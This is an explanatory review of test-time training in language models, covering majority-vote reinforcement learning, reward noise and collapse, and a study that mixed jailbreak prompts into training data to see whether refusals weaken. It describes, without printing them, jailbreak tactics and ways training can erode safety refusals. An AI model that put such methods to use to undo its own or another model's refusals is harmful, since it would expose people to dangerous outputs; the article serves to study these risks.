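# Safety risks of test-time training in language models

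## How a language model can learn from the prompts it receives

Test-time training is a family of methods that update a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using the inputs it receives after deployment, without correct answers to learn from. For most language models, the company fixes the weights after training and serves the same copy to everyone, so prompts do not change the model. Test-time training can make a model much better at problems unlike those in its original training data. It also gives the people who write the prompts some influence over the weights, and the same weights determine both the model's mathematical skill and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

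### Weights, gradient steps and frozen models

Each weight in a neural network sets how strongly one unit influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, equates learning with updating these weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully.

A language model with weights θ takes a piece of text and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. To train it, developers need a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. For ordinary text the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 means a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.2 means a loss of 1.6. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L(θ), records for each weight how fast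 the loss would rise if that weight went up. A gradient update moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a loss and makes the outputs that earned it more likely. Test-time training uses the same arithmetic as any other training, but happens later and on different data. It often leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Transformer compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. The added weights take little compute to train and are easy to discard.

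A chatbot that remembers a user's name is usually reading notes from a separate database, and praising its answer doesn't change its weights. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at the company, gave the commercial reason for keeping a model's weights fixed: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) still described language models as "trained once, frozen and deployed". In that paper's experiment, however, a model with 27 billion weights was given graded answers and edited some of its weights by its own reasoning, without the usual gradients. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen.

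A model can perform better with more computation even when its weights are fixed. *Sensi* (2026), a paper on game-playing agents, distinguishes between longer reasoning with fixed weights, gradient updates on each test case, and storing knowledge in a database that feeds the prompt. The same technique can be used with or without changing the weights. Suppose a model answers a question 64 times and returns the most common answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this test-time inference because the weights don't change. It becomes test-time training if the vote also decides which answers earn a reward and the weights are then updated to make those answers more likely.

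People disagree about whether developers need to update a model's weights at all. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents the argument that if six months of work experience fit into a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, developers may not need to write any of it into the weights. The essay's title, however, suggests that they will need to.

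### From rotated photographs to language models

The modern form of the idea comes from image recognition. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted classifiers that could handle photographs unlike their training data, such as blurred or noisy ones. A new photograph has no label, so there is no correct answer to train on. But a program can rotate the photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the rotation, for which the correct answer is known.

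The researchers trained a network on two tasks, naming the object in an image and guessing how the image had been rotated, with the early layers shared between them. For each test image, they took ten gradient steps on the rotation task using altered copies of that image, used the updated network to name the object, and then discarded the update. A second, "online" version took one step per image and kept the result for the next one. On standard photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, both versions beat an ordinary classifier by a large margin, and the online version did better still. On a larger image set, the online version's accuracy was still rising towards the end of a stream of 50,000 damaged pictures, although it was given no labels for them.

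Some years later, Hardt and Sun (2023) applied the method to language models in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*. For each text, they searched a large index for similar texts and trained the model on up to 50 of them before making predictions. Their models were small even for 2023, with 117 million to 1.3 billion weights. On computer code, prediction error, measured as the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, fell by more than 60%.

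Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tested the method on ARC, a collection of reasoning puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. They turned each puzzle into many small practice puzzles by holding out one of the example pairs and by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids. They trained a new LoRA adapter on these before the model attempted the real puzzle. With this training, the share of 80 puzzles that a model with one billion weights solved rose from 5% to 29%. A model with eight billion weights solved 53% of the full public validation set. Training a single adapter for all the puzzles worked less well than training one for each, which suggests that what a model learns from one puzzle can hurt its performance on another.

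Researchers have since used test-time training for different purposes. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) credits two systems that train on individual problems, TTT-Discover and AlphaProof, with superhuman results on open scientific and mathematical questions. Other work uses weight updates as memory for long texts. Yu Sun, first author of the 2019 paper, and Yejin Choi argue for this approach in NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026). *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) adapts existing language models to use it by updating part of their standard layers, chunk by chunk, as they read. We are mainly concerned here with updates meant to improve answers, but updating weights while reading raises a similar question about what else the updates change.

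### What the model trains on, and how long the change lasts

These methods differ first in their training data. The model may train on a single prompt, on a few examples that come with the prompt, or on a stream of prompts from many sources. The examples sometimes include answers, as the ARC pairs do, but the model is never given the correct answer to the question it must solve.

A prompt comes without the correct answer, so a method needs something else to train on, and that choice defines its objective. The simplest choice is the prompt itself. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) trains LoRA weights to predict the user's own text more accurately. The justification is a correlation observed across four specialist fields, where models that assigned higher probability to the prompt also assigned higher probability to the correct response.

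A second objective is to make the model more confident. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outputs. It is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) traces this approach to Tent, a 2020 method for image classifiers that lowers entropy on test inputs. The approach needs no second task like rotation, so it works on a model that somebody else has already trained, but it assumes that a confident model is usually correct.

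The third training signal is agreement among the model's own answers. The model answers the same question many times, and training treats the most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. Zuo and colleagues built test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) this way. The weakness of both confidence and agreement is that nothing outside the model checks the result. If most of the answers are wrong in the same way, the update makes that mistake more likely. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call this confirmation bias and recommend feedback from tools or people where errors have serious consequences.

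A system that updates its weights can restore the old ones after each answer, or keep the change and build on it. Niu and colleagues treat this choice as independent of the data used for the update, so a method can learn from one prompt and keep the result for months, or learn from a long sequence of events and then reset. Resetting after each answer confines a bad update to the request that caused it. Keeping the new weights lets the system accumulate what it learns, but errors also accumulate, sometimes until the model collapses and produces useless output. Resetting a long-running system occasionally is a compromise, but *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that existing schemes often reset at the wrong moment and erase useful knowledge along with the errors. Its own method resets selectively and tries to recover the useful knowledge.

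If the model's weights are reset after every request, a harmful prompt can change only the answer to that request. If the weights persist and many people share the model, one person's prompts can change the answers other people get. In TTRL, the weights persist from one batch of prompts to the next, at least within a run.

### Refusals and how researchers count failures

A language model trained only on internet text has no particular tendency to refuse requests, so developers add one afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimisation trains on such comparisons without a separate reward model, and constitutional AI replaces much of the human judgement with written principles and feedback from a model. All three methods change the model's weights, so later training can undo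 their effects. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites evidence that this happens even when the later data are harmless. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reviews work suggesting that safety training is easy to undo because it acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response, and that as few as 100 hostile examples can reverse much of it. This research concerns ordinary fine-tuning, in which someone chooses a dataset and supplies the responses to imitate. Test-time updates may consist of only a few steps with no supplied responses, so the research gives reason to worry about them but does not establish their effects.

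People also get past refusals without changing the model's weights, by using jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Some rephrase the request, some put it inside an elaborate template, and some append a string of characters that an automated search has found to work.

Researchers measure how often jailbreaks succeed by sending a model a set of jailbreak prompts and having a second model, the judge, label each response harmful or not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these prompts that get a response judged harmful. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama Guard 3, a model built for this kind of classification, as the judge. The ASR depends on the prompts as well as the model, so a low ASR on one set of prompts doesn't show that a model is safe in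 general. Before any test-time training, the paper's copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 1% on one collection of jailbreaks and 90% on another, whose creators had tuned it against that same model.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also reports ASR@10, the share of harmful prompts for which at least one of ten responses is judged harmful. This is a much harsher test than plain ASR. If every response had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, plain ASR would be about 5%, while ASR@10 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or roughly 40%. ASR@10 matters more for an attacker who can sample ten responses. The two figures should not be compared as if they measured the same thing.

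Judges also make mistakes. Antonelli and colleagues tested their judge, Llama 3 70B, on 300 responses that people had labelled. It was right 91% of the time, with 21 false alarms and six misses. It did far worse on degenerate output, the repetitive or copied text that a model may produce after too much training on one prompt. Their main benchmark has 50 harmful requests, so a single request changes ASR@10 by two percentage points, and a difference of that size means little.

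### One set of weights for two kinds of request

In their experiments on TTRL, Khattar and colleagues use "prompt injection" to mean adding prompts to the data on which a model trains at test time. Elsewhere in AI security, the phrase usually means hiding instructions in a web page or an email so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. An injected prompt in Khattar and colleagues' sense need not hijack anything and can even be an ordinary instruction, because it affects the model through training. The closest precedent is the poisoning of image classifiers, in which attackers add bad pictures to the test data to reduce the classifier's accuracy.

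Test-time training could harm more than a language model's accuracy. A deployed model should refuse harmful requests and solve harmless problems, and it receives both. Khattar and colleagues ask whether a model updated on a mixture of the two preserves that distinction, or whether training on one kind of prompt changes its behaviour on the other.

The update rule gives some reason to expect interference. Let A be a prompt on which the model trains and B some other behaviour, such as refusing a particular harmful request, each with its own loss. After one small step on A, the loss on B is approximately

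L_B(θ′) ≈ L_B(θ) − η ∇L_A(θ) · ∇L_B(θ)

The last term multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, training on A also improves B. If they point in opposite directions, it makes B worse. B stays about the same only if the sum is near zero. Sun and colleagues relied on the first case. They proved that, for a simple class of models, test-time training helps when the gradients of the rotation task and the naming task are, roughly speaking, correlated. Nobody designed mathematics problems and refusals so that their gradients would be either correlated or unrelated.

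The attack success rate is also not enough by itself. A model that refused every prompt or answered with gibberish would score 0% and solve no mathematics, provided the judge did not mistake the gibberish for a harmful answer. Khattar and colleagues therefore also track accuracy on competition mathematics as the weights change.

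## Majority-vote training on mathematics problems alone

Zuo and colleagues designed TTRL for questions with short answers that a program can compare, such as competition mathematics problems. Training on these problems alone can double or triple a model's accuracy, but it can also make the model highly confident in wrong answers. Both results occur because the algorithm updates the model's weights to favor the answer it gives most often.

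### One round of training

A round begins with a mathematics problem and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The model writes 64 responses, which often reach different answers because its choice of tokens is partly random. A program then copies the contents of each box, a step called answer extraction. Nothing outside the box affects the vote.

The most common extracted answer becomes the pseudo-label, ŷ. A response with the extracted answer a earns the reward

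r = 1 if a = ŷ, and r = 0 otherwise

The answer ŷ is the one with the most votes. Researchers call it the majority answer, though on a hard problem it may have only a tenth of the votes.

To save computation, the algorithm keeps only 32 of the 64 responses for the update. The update uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with the others written for the same prompt. Each response gets a score called the advantage:

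A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. GRPO also limits how much changing the probability of any one response can improve the training objective in a single update.

Suppose a group has only eight responses, and six of them agree. The rewards are six ones and two zeros, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.43. Each of the six majority responses gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.43, about +0.58. The other two each get (0 − 0.75)/0.43, about −1.73. The positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the negative ones to −3.46, and the two totals cancel in every group. If all eight responses agreed, each reward would equal the mean and the group would have no effect on the weights.

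The advantage applies to a whole response. A response that reaches the most common answer through bad reasoning gets the same reward as one that reaches it through good reasoning, and the update makes all the text in both more likely, including the reasoning and wording.

The model then moves on to other problems and later returns to this one, with new responses and a new vote each time. Zuo and colleagues went through MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, ten times. They went through AMC 30 times and the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) 80 times. Because each vote uses the latest weights, the pseudo-labels can get better or worse as training goes on.

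### The original gains

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions of one benchmark, without the correct answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses before and after training, including results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
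| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Majority-vote training produced large gains in mathematics. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its accuracy on the others, and on MATH-500 its learning curve came close to that of a model trained on the correct answers. Some models gained much less. Mistral-Nemo improved by about ten points on AMC and MATH-500 but fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME, where DeepSeek-Math-7B gained only 0.6 points.

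Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematical skill. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22% of the hardest. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71% of them, and its responses averaged 624 tokens. The untrained model may have known how to solve many of the easy problems but not finished with a boxed answer. If so, learning to stop and give an answer would raise its score considerably. The gain on the hardest problems was smaller, 17 points compared with 45 on the easiest.

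After Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, its average single response was over 20 points more accurate than a vote among 16 of its responses had been before training. This result is harder to explain, because it seems that a model that learns from its own votes should end up no more accurate than those votes.

### How a preference sharpens

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that majority-vote rewards make a model's already likely outputs more likely and its unlikely outputs rarer. They call this effect sharpening.

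They start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for changing the model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of the responses have moved from the old ones. A large β keeps the model close to where it was. For a fixed reward, this problem has an exact solution:

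π_new(y) = π_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability of response y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Majority responses have a reward of 1, so their probabilities are multiplied by e^(1/β) before the rescaling. All other responses are multiplied by 1. If p is the total probability of the responses that give the majority answer, its new value is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

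The odds, p/(1 − p), simply grow by a factor of e^(1/β) at each step.

If a model gives one answer 78% of the time and β is 1, the odds of that answer start at 0.78/0.22, or 3.5. They rise to 9.6 after one step, a probability of 90.6%, and to 26.2 after two, or 96.3%. If the correct answer was among the others and started at 15%, its probability falls to 6.4% and then to 2.5%. The formula does not depend on whether the majority is right or whether the prompt is about mathematics, which becomes important once the training data includes jailbreak prompts.

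These figures assume that each step reaches the exact solution. A real gradient update moves only part of the way, so the preference grows more slowly. He and colleagues proved that p still converges to 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes real progress towards the exact solution. Once p is close to 100%, the combined probability of all other answers shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step.

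In a test on four MATH-500 problems, a model was trained on each problem separately, with 1,024 responses per vote. On one problem, the leading answer's share of the responses rose from 6.6% at the start to 18% at step 10, 80% at step 20 and 99% at step 50. The other three problems showed much the same pattern, and the leading answer never changed.

If every problem behaved like this, a trained model could never beat its initial votes. But the theorem treats each problem alone, whereas a model uses the same weights for all of them. To test this difference, He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems one at a time. They rewarded confident responses rather than agreement between responses, but this should also produce sharpening. On 22 problems, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, two wrong answers became right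 and one right answer became wrong.

They then trained the model on six problems for which its most confident response was mostly wrong, again one at a time, and tracked its performance on two problems not used in training. The model went from failing both to solving both, so sharpening mistaken answers to one problem had helped it solve others. Training can get past the limit of the initial votes in this way, because training on some problems improves the model's responses to the rest before the next vote on them.

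### Collapse, and what "safe" means

The improvement does not last indefinitely. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first the model did as well as one trained on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Later its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, because its responses increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

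The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem. Some settings delayed the decline, but it eventually occurred under nearly all of them. When they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data. The choice of model mattered more. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs remained stable throughout.

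The size of the training set also affected whether training collapsed. In 600-step runs, sets of 512 or more problems caused collapse, but sets of 32 or 128 did not. The researchers repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems on three random selections, with the same result each time. Test-time training often uses small sets, so they also trained on 40 AMC problems from 2023. Accuracy rose and stayed up on both those problems and AIME 2024, so they describe test-time training as a "safe" application of these rewards.

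The proposed explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local weight changes, whereas thousands of problems force a general change in how it responds. The KL divergence from the original model supports this, reaching only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. A further test used 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every pseudo-label was still wrong and the model's votes were approaching unanimity, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved.

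He and colleagues use "safe" to mean free of collapse. They count this last run as a success because the model kept its general mathematical ability, although the run left it confidently wrong about the problems it had trained on. Their evidence concerns mathematics and does not directly show whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. The small KL divergence does not show this either, because they measured it on the training problems, and the model's responses to other kinds of prompt could have changed much more.

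### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

Majority-vote training on a small set of mathematics problems can reduce a model's accuracy on those problems. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose accuracy on them was 0.8% before training. Hardly any of the pseudo-labels were correct at any point in the run. Agreement among the responses nevertheless rose to nearly 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

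Wang and colleagues distinguish two errors in majority voting. The first, which they call population-majority bias, occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong, so that it would win the vote even with unlimited responses. The second, sampling error, occurs when the most probable answer is right but another answer happens to win among the sampled responses. Sampling more responses reduces this second error.

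Their analysis uses a simplified case with two possible answers. Let p be the probability that a single response is correct, and let m be the number of independent responses. The probability that the vote differs from the model's true preference is then at most

exp(−2m(p − 1/2)²)

With 64 responses and p = 0.6, the exponent is −2 × 64 × 0.01, or −1.28, and the bound is 28%. The actual probability is lower, about 5% if a coin toss settles ties. With p = 0.7, the exponent is −5.12 and the bound is 0.6%. A modest increase in the model's preference therefore makes the vote far more dependable, and so does adding more votes. With 256 responses, the bound at p = 0.6 also falls to 0.6%.

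Suppose instead that p is 0.3, so the model prefers the wrong answer. The term (p − 1/2)² and the bound are the same as for 0.7, but the bound now limits the chance that the vote is correct. With 64 responses, the vote is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. Adding responses makes the majority steadier but brings the error rate closer to 100%. When Wang and colleagues compared votes among 16, 32 and 64 responses on AMC, the larger votes produced steadier pseudo-labels and smoother progress. They also point out that the model's own answers give no way to tell whether the majority is correct.

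Real mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so a correct answer can win with 20% of the votes if the errors are scattered, or lose with 40% if enough of them agree. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong answer appears seven times and the correct one four times. The four correct responses get no reward, and GRPO then gives them negative advantages, so the update makes them less likely. The paper also analyses correlated responses, which the bound above excludes, and finds that the vote then gives a biased estimate of the true reward.

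Wang and colleagues report worse results for plain TTRL than the original ones. They ran it with five models on six benchmarks, and three of the 30 runs collapsed before the end, including two on AIME 2025. In another, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct dropped from 39.5% to 10.9% as it trained on 1,351 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Most of the other runs improved on the starting model. Wang and colleagues always scored the final version of a model rather than the best one along the way, arguing that a user without the answers cannot know when a decline has begun. Zuo and colleagues suggest watching signals that need no answers, such as the level of agreement, but that signal kept improving during the AIME 2025 collapse.

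### Where the noise in the reward comes from

A wrong pseudo-label can still produce mostly correct rewards, which reduces the damage it does. A response with a different wrong answer doesn't match the pseudo-label, so it correctly gets a reward of zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the initial votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have produced. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total.

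In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for incorrect rewards. They sampled 64 responses per problem and compared how often each answer appeared with whether it was right. On 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, answers that appeared at least 45 times were mostly correct, and those that appeared at most five times were mostly wrong. For answers in between, frequency was a poor predictor of correctness.

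Answers of medium frequency cause two kinds of error. A wrong one may win the vote and earn a reward, and a correct one may lose and earn nothing. Yu and colleagues identify these answers as the main source of noise in the reward, but their experiments suggest that removing them is not enough. When they trained on a balanced selection that left these answers out, average accuracy across three benchmarks changed by only +0.2 and −0.3 points for two models, although it rose by 3.4 points for a third.

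They found a second problem in GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the group of eight described earlier, six responses agreed and each got an advantage of +0.58. If only two agree and the other six all differ, the two get +1.73 each and the rest get −0.58. The update therefore reinforces each majority response more strongly when agreement is weaker. This makes sense when responses are graded against known correct answers, since a rare correct response is then especially worth learning from. In TTRL, however, a small number of rewarded responses means the model is unsure and the pseudo-label is probably unreliable.

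The same arithmetic makes the "lucky hit" less reassuring. If five of 32 responses share one wrong answer and the other 27 are wrong in different ways, the 27 zeros are all correct, so 84% of the rewards are right. But each of the five gets an advantage of +2.32 and each of the 27 gets −0.43, for totals of +11.6 and −11.6. All of the positive advantage goes to a single wrong answer, so counting correct rewards understates how much the update favours it.

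To test their explanation, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B again with fixed advantages in place of normalised ones. It scored 20.6% on AIME 2024 and 75.0% on MATH-500, against 15.8% and 73.0% with ordinary TTRL. These gains fit their explanation, but they come from one small model and are modest, with the AIME gain amounting to about one and a half problems. The section on defences covers other repairs to the reward.

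### How wrong answers lock in

The theory of sharpening predicts that an answer's early lead turns into near-certainty. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked what happened to the correct answers to individual problems as three models trained. They recorded how often the winning answer changed from one step to the next, which they call the flip rate.

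Early in training, the flip rate is high and the correct answer still wins some of the votes. Then one answer pulls ahead, the flips stop and the alternatives disappear. Lin and colleagues call the early period the "correct-answer extinction window". On MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got wrong by the end of training, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. While the flip rate was high, 41% of the sampled responses were correct, compared with 3% after it fell. Problems that got worse in this way seldom recovered. The window closed sooner on the harder AIME problems, and the effect was weaker in stronger models.

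Of all the problems tracked, 44.5% were solvable by the model both before and after training. On 21.6%, a model that had been able to find the answer became less accurate, and only 0.7% were newly learned. Results varied widely between models. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of the problems and learned 0.2%. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%, since it could solve most of the problems from the start and its majority answers were usually right.

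The figures for Llama are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Lin and colleagues report an average loss of 63 percentage points on degraded problems. If more than half the problems lost that much, overall accuracy should have fallen by over 30 points, because the remaining problems did not improve nearly enough to offset the loss. Yet in their main results, ordinary TTRL raises the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures may conflict because they come from different points in training. Until that is clear, the share of problems that TTRL damages is uncertain. The evidence for the locking-in itself is stronger, because Wang and colleagues saw it in their AIME 2025 run with a different model.

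The flips also seem to conflict with He and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the same answer wins every vote, but differences between the experiments could explain this. He and colleagues checked their assumption with 1,024 responses on one problem at a time, which allows little sampling error and no interference from other problems. Lin and colleagues used 64 responses and trained on whole benchmarks. Under those conditions, the leading answer can change several times at first, and the theorem describes what happens after one answer is clearly ahead.

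When the majority answer is wrong, GRPO makes it hard for the correct answer to return. If 31 of 32 responses share a wrong answer and one is correct, the correct response gets an advantage of −5.6 and each of the others gets +0.18, so the update pushes hardest against the only correct response. Once all 32 agree, every advantage is zero and the problem no longer affects the weights. After that, only training on other prompts can change the model's answer.

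## Jailbreak prompts mixed into the mathematics problems

TTRL can run on any prompt, including a jailbreak prompt. The model writes its 64 responses as usual, a program extracts something from each to count as an answer, and the update favours the responses that match the most common answer. Khattar and colleagues mixed jailbreak prompts into a set of competition mathematics problems to see how this affects a model's refusals. They concluded that the training amplifies existing behaviour, so a model that mostly refuses becomes safer and one that mostly complies becomes more harmful. Harmful responses became rarer in nearly all their runs, but the evidence that training makes mostly compliant models more harmful is much weaker.

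### The set-up

The January 2026 workshop paper covers two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A March preprint extends the experiment to five, adding a Qwen model with half a billion weights and Llama models with one and three billion. All five are "instruct" models, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

The mathematics problems came from AMC, a set of 83. The main experiment added about 50 jailbreak prompts, equal to 60% of that set and 37% of the combined data. Each run drew its prompts from one of three collections: JailbreakV-28k, a large benchmark of jailbreak prompts; WildJailbreak, which draws on tactics people have used against chatbots in the wild; or Llama Artifacts, which was tuned against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Testing five models with each collection gave 15 results.

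Training followed the usual TTRL recipe for 250 or 350 steps. At eight prompts per step, 350 steps cover the mixed data about 21 times, so each jailbreak prompt would be voted on about that many times.

The training objective had no KL penalty, so little besides a low learning rate and GRPO's limit on each update kept the models close to their starting point.

To measure the effect, the researchers tested each model on prompts it had not trained on, drawn from the same collections. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses.

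### Mathematics alone

As a control, Khattar and colleagues ran TTRL on the AMC problems alone. They report that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k started at 22% and then moved between 21% and 25%. The rate on the other two collections also varied a little without rising, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct behaved in the same way. On their workshop poster, they conclude that training on mathematics leaves a model's harmfulness unchanged.

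The range of 21% to 25% seems to describe a curve averaged over ten steps. Individual readings in the same plot vary from about 13% to 32%. Chance alone would produce that much scatter if each reading used roughly 100 prompts, so a difference of a few points between the start and end of a run is weak evidence of a real change.

A bigger exception appears in the preprint's control runs, where the attack success rate of Llama-3B-Instruct on one of the collections fell by 30 points even though the model had trained only on mathematics. TTRL on harmless problems can evidently change how a model responds to jailbreaks, in this case by reducing harmful responses. A fall of similar size in a run with injected prompts may therefore have nothing to do with those prompts.

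Still, none of this suggests that mathematics alone makes models more harmful, and related work is consistent with that. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a known correct one. This training improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety across five adversarial safety benchmarks. The paper also proves upper limits on how far safety can drift, but the proofs assume a KL constraint, which the TTRL runs did not have, so the limits are not guaranteed to hold for those runs.

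Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals, but TTRL on mathematics did not. One possible reason is that fine-tuning usually pulls a model towards responses that somebody else wrote, while TTRL only changes the likelihood of responses the model wrote itself. This would make the model less likely to drift towards a new style in which refusals are rare. Khattar and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the Llama-3B result shows that drift can still happen.

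### What changed when the jailbreak prompts went in

The table compares runs with and without injected prompts. It gives the approximate lowest and highest attack success rates during each run, in per cent, based on the plots in the workshop paper.

| Model | Test prompts | Mathematics only | With jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | JailbreakV-28k | 13–32 | 10–30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | WildJailbreak | 33–47 | 0–40 |
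| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama Artifacts | 65–90 | 65–90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | JailbreakV-28k | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WildJailbreak | 0–7 | 0–5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama Artifacts | 88–96 | 65–95 |

The clearest effect is for Qwen on WildJailbreak. Its rate started at 40% and at some point came close to zero, whereas in the control run it never went below about 33%. Khattar and colleagues call such a fall safety amplification. They also report it for Qwen on JailbreakV-28k and for Llama on WildJailbreak, though Llama's rate there started so low that it can only have fallen a few points. On JailbreakV-28k, Llama's rate started at about 1% and had almost no room to fall.

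The workshop paper reports "weak harmfulness amplification" for both models on Llama Artifacts, though it says Llama's rate "rises slightly or stays near its high baseline". The label is too generous, because a rate that stays near its baseline has not been amplified. Qwen's rates cover about the same range with and without the jailbreak prompts. With the prompts, Llama's rate dropped at one point to around 65%, well below any reading in its control run.

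The table groups all 15 of the preprint's results by how the model responded to most of the test prompts before training.

| Before training, the model | Results | Rate fell | No change | Rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly refused | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| mostly complied | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If training amplifies existing behaviour, the attack success rate should fall in the top row and rise in the bottom row. This rule correctly predicts 12 of the 15 results, counting the unchanged result as a miss. A much cruder rule, that training on jailbreak prompts always lowers the attack success rate, correctly predicts 13.

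Only the three models in the bottom row can tell these rules apart, and they went in different directions:

- One rate fell from 74% to zero.
- One rose from 82% to 94%.
- The rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the prompts tuned against it went from 90% to 88%.

The 12-point rise is the only sign of harmfulness amplification in this part of the study. The 74-point fall is six times as large and is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

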